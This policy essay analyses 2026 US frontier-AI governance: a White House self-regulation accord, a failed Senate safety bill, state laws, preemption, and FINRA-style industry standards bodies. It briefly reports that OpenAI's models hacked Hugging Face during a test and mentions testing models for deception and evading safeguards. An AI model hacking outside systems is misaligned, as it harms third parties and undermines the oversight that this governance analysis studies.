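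The White House has since added some detail. Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a group that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards those auditors will check are settled.

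#### How people read it

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets Sacks's statement as declaring the job done.

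Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, described the accord more modestly, as "a start", although Zuckerberg did not say what should come next.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Tom Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is largely right about the September text, but the standards due in January could partly answer it, depending on who writes them and how strict they are.

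Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting an earlier proposal from AI companies to share oversight with governments, provided that the standards were enforceable and that governments and civil society helped to set them. Google, Amazon and Meta donate to Brookings, so its criticism of the accord is harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

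### Why the companies signed

The accord's timing and the administration's description of it suggest that someone wanted to avoid a law, but it is less clear that this was the companies' main reason for signing.

Some of the signatories have worked against regulation. Birhane and colleagues note that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, helped form a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums) that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii pointed to a financial motive, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves or maximize the value of their shares.

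But executives had spent the two weeks before the accord asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their increasingly urgent warnings met political resistance in Washington. Huamani and Chan observe that the industry's plans for a slowdown depended partly on government regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. That support is hard to reconcile with Brockman's super PAC, unless OpenAI wanted a particular kind of law or Brockman and his company wanted different things.

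Asking for regulation can also be self-serving. In Stigler's theory, an established industry may want rules because new competitors find them harder to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. It says that both AI companies and the professionals whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, would try to influence the regulator. Critics who accuse the companies of capture therefore can't assume that a new agency would escape it.

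California's and New York's laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a large developer that supports these laws is mostly accepting costs that its small competitors will not pay. OpenAI opposed California's law, then asked for a stronger one after its models had hacked Hugging Face. It may have changed its mind about the danger, or about how opposition would look by then.

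Lawsuits are another possible motive, as they were at Asilomar. Duball reports that OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a company has reasons to adopt outside audits whatever Congress does, because it may later have to convince a judge that it was careful.

The signatories probably had different mixes of these motives. The clearest statements against regulation came from the White House, so the accusation that the accord was meant to keep government out fits Trump better than Amodei.

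### The bill that failed the same day

On the day of the accord, the Senate declined to consider a bill that would have regulated the same companies. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent to pass it, and that Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

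Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to do the following:

- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

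The first duty would have required developers to give the government access to models before their release, which an executive order of June 2026 had left voluntary.

Cruz objected to the bill before the White House released the text of the accord later that day, which suggests that the accord did not kill the bill. Cruz and his colleagues did know about the meeting, and Schatz contrasted the bill with voluntary self-regulation in his speech. But Cruz gave other reasons for objecting. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

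The bill's defeat also shows little about how many senators opposed it, because a single objection is enough to block a bill under unanimous consent. Warner's bill did not yet have a number. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, publicly supported mandatory testing before release. A close vote in which members cited the accord would have been much stronger evidence.

The accord may have made it easier to do nothing. Leaving the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. This is the best direct evidence that a legislator treated the promises as a substitute for a law. But Johnson also gave reporters other reasons, saying that new technology had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Two weeks earlier, before the accord, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress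 far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation.

So the accord's effect on federal law was probably small. If the companies had refused to sign, Trump would still have opposed a law, and one senator could still have blocked Warner's request. Their refusal might have embarrassed the administration into supporting something stronger, but there is no public evidence that the administration was close to doing so.

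### Promises that became law

The federal government once turned some of the developers' promises into duties. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The companies had already promised to do such tests. The order was easy to revoke because Congress had never passed it into law, and President Trump did so in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

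State legislators have taken more durable action by passing AI laws. New York and Illinois followed California, and their laws are described in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Earlier voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The frameworks that Anthropic began in 2023 and 16 companies promised in Seoul |
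| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same frameworks, partly by way of California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Outside reviews of developers, such as METR's of Anthropic |

California codified AI companies' voluntary commitments, and its legislators said they were building on what the companies already did. This is the strongest evidence against the view that such commitments prevent legislation.

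However, the legislators codified the duty to publish but not the promise companies had made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it before she signed the law. Because SB 53 included no duty to stop, it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its own commitment to pause, which the company did less than two months after the law took effect.

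This pattern suits developers, who find the promise to publish much easier to keep. The voluntary promises may have shaped the law by making publication look like the normal way to regulate AI. Alternatively, governors may just have been wary of a ban that nobody could define precisely, or the companies may have lobbied successfully against it. These explanations are hard to separate because any of them could have produced the same three laws.

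With outside audits, the law came first. Illinois made them compulsory in July 2026, and the six companies promised them at the White House in September, so the promise can hardly have been the law's model. But the promise should take effect sooner, because the companies are supposed to have auditors by the end of 2026 and Illinois does not require an audit until 2028. A voluntary commitment can therefore be useful even after a legislature has acted.

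### The campaign against state laws

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to displace them through federal preemption. That effort is separate from the question of whether voluntary rules forestall a law.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Later that year Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

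Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and asked officials to draft a bill to override the laws. Only Congress, or a court applying federal law or the Constitution, can override a state's statute, so the order couldn't ban state AI regulations, though Birhane and colleagues describe it as "banning" them. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

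The administration then issued a national policy framework for AI. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler complains that it would keep accountability voluntary and leave nobody in control of the companies that control the technology.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A bill that only overrides state laws now seems unlikely to pass, and so does a strict federal law that Trump dislikes. If anything passes before 2029, it may be a trade in which Democrats accept some federal preemption in return for federal safety rules. Cruz, a Republican, hinted at such a trade when he said that federal standards must also address the patchwork of state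 laws.

Whether the public would gain from this depends on what the federal rules contain. A federal law that required annual audits everywhere and displaced only weaker rules would be an improvement. One that enacted the September accord and displaced all other rules might not be, since it could eliminate Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline. The universities that lobbied for strong federal preemption in the 1978 recombinant DNA bill likewise wanted to escape stricter local rules.

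Politicians have mostly not cited voluntary commitments as a reason to displace state laws. Trump, in his order, and Cruz, in his speech, argued instead that fifty sets of rules burden companies and that the United States is in a race with China. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina came closest when he said, on the day of the accord, that Washington's work, including finding out which "self-imposed regs" the industry could operate within, should probably instruct state legislatures. He was suggesting that states might follow the industry's rules, not that Congress should override the states. Among scholars, Gavoor has gone further, arguing that codified self-regulation could support federal preemption. Politicians may adopt this argument once the companies have auditors and minimum standards to point to.

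### Promises and threats since 2023

If developers restrain themselves to avoid a law, they should promise more when a law looks likely and weaken their promises when it looks less likely, and their promises should reduce the demand for a law. The American record only partly fits these predictions.

| Date | Prospect of regulation | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Rising: the White House was preparing an executive order | Seven companies signed the first White House commitments |
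| January–February 2025 | Falling: Trump revoked Biden's order | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published the frameworks they had promised; Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons |
| February 2026 | Mixed: SB 53 was in force, but the administration was attacking state laws | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause |
| September 2026 | Mixed: alarm was growing, but Trump opposed a law | Six companies signed the accord |
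| November–December 2026 | Rising: Democrats won control of Congress | Anthropic delayed training a model by six weeks; the six companies accepted deadlines for auditors |

The 2023 commitments fit the first prediction well. The September 2026 accord fits it less well, because a federal law did not look likely, although state regulation had become a real threat. The hacking incidents are an obvious alternative explanation. They alarmed the public, the senators and probably the executives, so they could have produced both the accord and Warner's bill without either affecting the other. But the September alarm doesn't explain why the labs began talks about a standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) points out that those talks had begun earlier.

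The evidence fits the second prediction somewhat better. Google and Anthropic both gave up burdensome promises when a federal law seemed remote, and Anthropic named the lack of regulation among its reasons. But four companies published their frameworks within weeks of Trump's revoking Biden's order, when the threat of regulation had just fallen. Writing a framework is less burdensome than forgoing military contracts, so this pattern is consistent with the idea that developers abandon the most burdensome promises first, though competition could again explain it. Developers usually apply one safety policy worldwide, so researchers can't compare how the same company behaves under strong and weak legislatures.

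The elections should have been the best test, since they changed the chance of a law without revealing anything new about the technology. Developers made further promises in the following weeks, but most had earlier origins. The deadlines for auditors put the September accord into effect. On December 4, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the negotiations had started two months earlier, after King Charles invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. Anthropic's delay is a more plausible response to the elections, though Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons, and the company had just sold shares to the public. The elections may have encouraged the delay, but there is no way to tell.

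There is little sign that the promises reduced public demand for a law. Roll Call reported that Americans were growing more skeptical of AI in September, after three years of voluntary commitments. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups did well, although AI seemed to decide few races. Demand might have been higher still without the promises. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voluntary programs reassure people most when the whole industry joins, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign the September accord. The public also knew that companies with safety commitments had let their models hack other people's computers.

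### What the public may have lost

Harm is the hardest part of the accusation to judge, because the accord is only two months old and no alternative was ever tried. Warner's bill comes closest to a specific alternative. It would have given an official body access to new models, prompt reports of accidents and the power to enforce its standards, none of which the accord provides.

The bill might not have prevented the accidents that prompted it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about access 45 days before release could have taken effect too late. The bill's security controls might have done more, depending on how the board wrote them.

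The accident does reveal a weakness in relying on a company's internal checks. As Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also disregard warnings from the internal team that the accord requires. The outside auditor and the board committee are supposed to help, because they can bypass the executives. But the company hires the auditor, whereas it could not have dismissed the AI Safety Board.

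The state laws limit the loss for now. People in Ohio can read a framework that a developer publishes for California, and a company that makes a model safer to satisfy an auditor in Illinois will probably not sell a more dangerous version elsewhere. People in the other 47 states therefore get much of the benefit without laws of their own. Everyone would lose this benefit if Congress displaced the state laws and relied on the accord instead. Even now, none of the main duties in the three laws requires a developer to stop if it can't make a model safe, so the public still depends on the companies to decide to stop.

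## Self-regulatory bodies with and without a government supervisor

Companies can withdraw voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive, and definitions written into law can go out of date within a year. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could avoid both problems if the industry wrote and updated the rules and a government agency made them binding on everyone. American stockbrokers have worked under a version of this system since the 1930s, and in July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed one for AI. By September, however, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body with no government supervisor. The lack of a supervisor would matter mainly if one of the companies refused to obey the body.

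### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) grew out of an association that brokers formed in 1939, under a law that let them police one another with oversight from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes how the system works today and argues for copying it.

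A firm that trades securities for customers has to join FINRA, and so do its individual brokers. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA has no rival, so a firm can't avoid a rule it dislikes by joining another body.

FINRA writes the rules within limits that the SEC sets. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often take a few months. The SEC can also amend a rule itself.

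Suppose a broker in Tulsa moves a retired couple's savings into a risky fund because it pays him a higher commission, and FINRA's examiners notice when they inspect his firm's records. FINRA can fine him, make him repay the couple, suspend him or permanently bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can bring its own case.

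This system has failed more than once. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. By avoiding them, the dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor had not stopped them, and in 1996 the SEC took enforcement action against it. The reforms that followed gave the public more seats on its board, and public members now have to outnumber industry members. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority again, a change that an unsupervised body could make without permission.

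The economists could catch the Nasdaq dealers because prices were public. Outsiders have no comparable record of what happens inside an AI company, so a lax self-regulatory body for AI might go unnoticed for longer.

Critics also say that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who thought some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may have applied the label too readily, but FINRA's decision to label no firms is hard to defend under almost any standard.

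### A plan for AI, with the government in it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026. The body would be modeled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, though Hassabis did not say how many seats the large companies would get. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need a lot of computing power and staff who could otherwise work for AI companies.

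The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. This would catch capable models that developers trained efficiently, which SB 53's computing threshold misses. The body would test frontier models for skills such as hacking, for help with biological weapons, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. It would update the tests about every three months. At first it would consult the developers when writing them, but later it would keep some secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

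Developers would begin by voluntarily sharing models "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing a model the evening before its launch. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis thought this could happen quickly, but he gave no date and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. He is right to worry, because the companies would have the most influence over the timetable while they could still withdraw.

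Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. FINRA does nothing comparable, but that power might be the most valuable one an AI body could have. A slowdown that bound every leading developer would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called the plan thoughtful. David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, said it was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. His reason fits the accusation that self-governance exists to keep government out. But the plan does not fit that accusation well, because it ends in a compulsory test before release, which few opponents of regulation would want.

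#### The Treasury's version

The Trump administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. An independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street would help set its standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled how the regulator would be funded, what it would test, or what the SEC would do.

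The companies had an unusual reason to like the idea: a regulator with published tests would have constrained the government as well as them. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its best models, and it had asked OpenAI to make significant changes to a model before release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. In July they therefore hoped to avoid unpredictable orders from officials more than a statute.

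An executive order could probably have set up a voluntary body, but not one that companies had to obey. The SEC can supervise FINRA because Congress gave it power over securities, but that power does not cover the safety of AI models. Thomas's design therefore starts with an act of Congress that would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain size or spending thresholds to join a self-regulatory organization. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, which most of the leading developers have already joined, as that organization. Each company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

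### The plan without the government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an industry body when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later OpenAI said it was working with its two rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

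The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

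If these accounts are right, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a government supervisor for their standards body and were not trying to keep the government away from it. They did not get one, partly because other technology executives wanted less oversight. An industry body could still end up taking the place of a regulator, but the wish to keep the government out would have come mostly from people who never supported the body.

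The Standards Authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turning the developers' existing promises into specific practices;
- certifying outside auditors.

Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that already does some testing. They also had not said how it would enforce anything.

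The names under discussion suggest that the companies wanted credibility with both parties. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports. The planners had not contacted everyone on the list. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization.

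As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. Unless the Standards Authority opens by December 31, the signatories of the September accord will have to choose their outside auditors before it has certified any.

### One model, two bodies

An invented case shows what a supervisor would change. A developer called Larkspur plans to release a model on June 1. Its standards body tests whether the model can help a biology graduate fix the laboratory mistakes that usually stop an amateur from growing a dangerous virus. The body allows a model to help fix at most 20 percent of those mistakes, and this one helps fix 45 percent. A competitor is about to release a similar model, and Larkspur expects a two-month delay to cost $300 million.

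So far it makes no difference whether the body has a supervisor. Either way, the same experts could have written the same test, and the body would ask Larkspur to add safeguards and take further tests. If Larkspur builds a good filter for dangerous questions and passes three weeks later, the public is equally safe under both systems. Most cases might end this way, since Larkspur doesn't want to help anyone grow a virus.

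But Larkspur might decide that the test is silly because the model only repeats what is in textbooks. It can resign from an unsupervised body on May 31 and release the model the next day. The body could announce that the model had failed, if the membership agreement allowed this, and some customers might leave. Under the kind of supervised body that Thomas proposes, Larkspur can't avoid the rules by resigning. The body can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law, and if it fails to act, the government agency can sue. Larkspur can take its complaint about the test to the agency on appeal, and then to a court.

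A government supervisor also makes a difference if the body weakens its own standard. Suppose the other members expect their own models to fail next, so the body raises its limit from 20 percent to 50. The supervisor could reverse the change or refuse to approve it. Without a supervisor, Larkspur's model passes, and the company can truthfully advertise that it meets the industry's safety standard. This might be worse than having no standard, because customers would rely on it.

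Bad rules do more damage when they are compulsory. Suppose Larkspur's competitors had designed the test so that Larkspur's model would fail. Larkspur could ignore an unsupervised body, but a supervised one could keep a harmless product off the market for months while Larkspur appealed. The agency therefore has to protect companies from the body, as well as protecting the public.

The systems differ less than they seem to. Hassabis's body would have had a supervisor from the start, but Larkspur could have declined to share the model during the body's voluntary stage. SB 53 can also give an unsupervised body's rules some legal force. If Larkspur promised in its safety framework to obey the Standards Authority, California could enforce that promise, but the maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the $300 million that Larkspur would lose by waiting.

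A supervisor also can't recall a model whose weights are public. If Larkspur lets people download the model on June 1, a suspension order on June 3 won't remove the copies they already have. For open models, a supervised body is useful almost entirely because it can act before release.

### Paying one's own examiner

In every version of the plan, the companies would pay for their own oversight. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage bonds paid an agency to rate them, and could switch to another if the first was strict. Agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

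The comparison with rating agencies is a good one, but being paid by the banks was only half of the agencies' problem. They also had to please the banks because the banks could choose a different agency. Brokers pay for FINRA too, but they can't switch to another regulator, so an individual firm can't punish FINRA for a harsh decision by withholding its fees. The danger is that the industry as a whole will influence FINRA, which is slower and easier for outsiders to see. By this reasoning, compulsory fees to a single AI body would be fairly safe. Voluntary dues to the Standards Authority would be riskier, since a body with perhaps a dozen members would struggle without a large member's dues. The auditors in the September accord are most like the rating agencies, because each developer hires its own.

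Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by who pays for it. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards for what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, which is expensive but less open to manipulation. Public-interest institutions would do the testing, perhaps combining RAND's experience in classified research with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights. Developers would have to commit money and access for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad result.

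This would deal with most of the conflict of interest, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards every year. Congress could, but the body would then depend on annual budgets, which an SRO is supposed to avoid. Staffing would also remain a problem, because most of the people who can test frontier models well work for the companies that build them, or could easily do so later.

### Cartels and rivals

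Competitors who meet to agree on who may sell what look like a cartel. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics think the leading companies' safety proposals are partly an attempt to shut out smaller rivals, and names Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, as one objector. 李 mentions the same worry about open-source developers, who might have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments, but could come under the rules once their models were capable enough.

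This worry has some support in American history. The National Fire Protection Association, whose fire codes are a standard example of good private rules, also writes the country's main electrical code. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed one of its meetings with 230 new members to defeat a proposal to allow plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that the antitrust laws applied to the steel companies' conduct.

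Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of complying with safety rules would not be what keeps new companies out. This is a fair point about paperwork, but it is less convincing about a test that a particular kind of model can't pass. The plastic-pipe makers could also have afforded the association's membership fee, so cost was not their obstacle.

Government supervision helps protect a self-regulatory organization (SRO) from antitrust liability. Because Congress wrote the SRO system into law, FINRA can coordinate its members' conduct without breaking the antitrust laws. This protection has limits. The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against it because no regulator had the power to review the order. An unsupervised AI body would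 be in a similar position if its members agreed to delay their models or to stop supplying a company that had failed a test. Publishing a test method would carry much less antitrust risk.

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. It would make incident reporting easier, but would not obviously cover a joint slowdown. A self-regulatory body without a government supervisor could therefore help companies share threat information, which they already have reasons to do, but would take a legal risk if it organized a slowdown, which is the step that most needs coordination.

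### What Congress may hand to a private body

A supervised body can face a constitutional challenge because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and courts let private bodies help regulate people only if a government agency stays in control. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on this question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thinks that existing government systems can't detect the risks of advanced models or judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate. If he is right, there is reason to want private expertise but also to doubt that an agency could supervise it. Courts might not consider an agency to be in control if it approves whatever the experts send it.

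When courts review a private body that writes rules, they look at whether its government supervisor can change those rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write national rules on doping and track safety in horse racing, and let the Federal Trade Commission check only whether the rules were consistent with the law. A federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022 because the commission could not change a rule it thought unwise. Congress gave the commission that power the following month, though litigation over enforcement continued.

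Thomas tries to meet this requirement by giving the agency the final say over both rules and penalties, but emergencies would still be difficult. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. An order to withdraw a company's only important model might raise the same objection. An AI agency would need its own experts to confirm such an order within hours. The Standards Authority would avoid the constitutional problem, but only because it would have no government power.

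### From both sides of the argument about government

FINRA's history gives libertarians, such as those at the Cato Institute, reason to fear creeping federal control. Brokers formed its predecessor as a voluntary body. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC the power to rewrite the body's rules, in 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers, and after 1996 the SEC changed the body's board. FINRA now resembles a government agency in many ways, but the people it investigates lack the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination that they would have against the government. Thomas thinks Congress could include similar protections in the law that creates an AI body.

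For AI, the usual reply is that the federal government already exerts control, in a less orderly way. A company that had to disable its models under export controls might prefer a supervisor that publishes its rules and allows appeals. This reply holds only if officials would stop giving separate orders once the body existed, and a law would have to guarantee that. Hassabis openly planned for the body to become compulsory, so he would share the libertarians' prediction.

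Progressives worry that an SRO would leave the government with too small a role. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues that SROs can be part of AI regulation but can't replace public oversight. The 2008 crisis illustrates this. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest independent investment banks through a program they could leave at any time. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman ended the program, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

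That program had a government supervisor but was voluntary, so its failure counts against a voluntary stage like Hassabis's at least as much as against SROs. Defenders can also say that FINRA's main job was to protect brokers' customers, and that nobody had asked it to keep investment banks solvent. But this is close to Steele's point that an SRO deals with the risks in its charter, and legislators may assume it is dealing with the rest. Thomas would limit his proposed body to catastrophic risks and leave out job losses and copyright. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. Critics similarly complained that Asilomar's agenda was too narrow.

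### Licensed regulators and liability shields

Two other designs would let private bodies compete. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition should encourage regulators to find cheaper ways to make models safe. It could also encourage them to be lenient, as it did with credit rating agencies, so the government has to be able to tell which regulators are failing. Thomas objects that the government would have to run its own tests to do this, duplicating the work it had paid others to do. A few spot checks might be enough to catch common problems, but they would reveal little about rare disasters.

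Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, developers could join a private body certified by the government and in return get protection from certain lawsuits. If the body lost its certification through one member's carelessness, all the members would lose their protection, which would give them a reason to watch one another and avoid lax bodies. California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, proposes a similar arrangement. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and companies that passed their checks would get liability benefits.

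| Design | Must developers take part? | Who writes the detailed rules? | What can happen to one that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO (Thomas) | Yes | The industry's body, subject to an agency's approval | Fines or suspension of its models |
| Standards Authority, as reported | Apparently not | The industry's body | Bad publicity; other penalties undecided |
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Licensed private regulators, to meet the government's goals | It may not deploy its model |
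| Private governance with a liability shield | No | Certified private bodies | It remains open to lawsuits |
| SB 813 | No | Licensed verifiers, under a state commission's standards | It gets no liability benefits |

The less a company fears lawsuits, the less the liability shield appeals to it. If a company worth $40 billion has a model that could cause $400 billion of damage, it can lose at most $40 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to consider the other nine-tenths of the damage, and protection from lawsuits is worth correspondingly less to it. The shield would probably work better for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, than for the catastrophes that an AI standards body is mainly meant to prevent. It might also make it harder for people injured by a certified model to get compensation.

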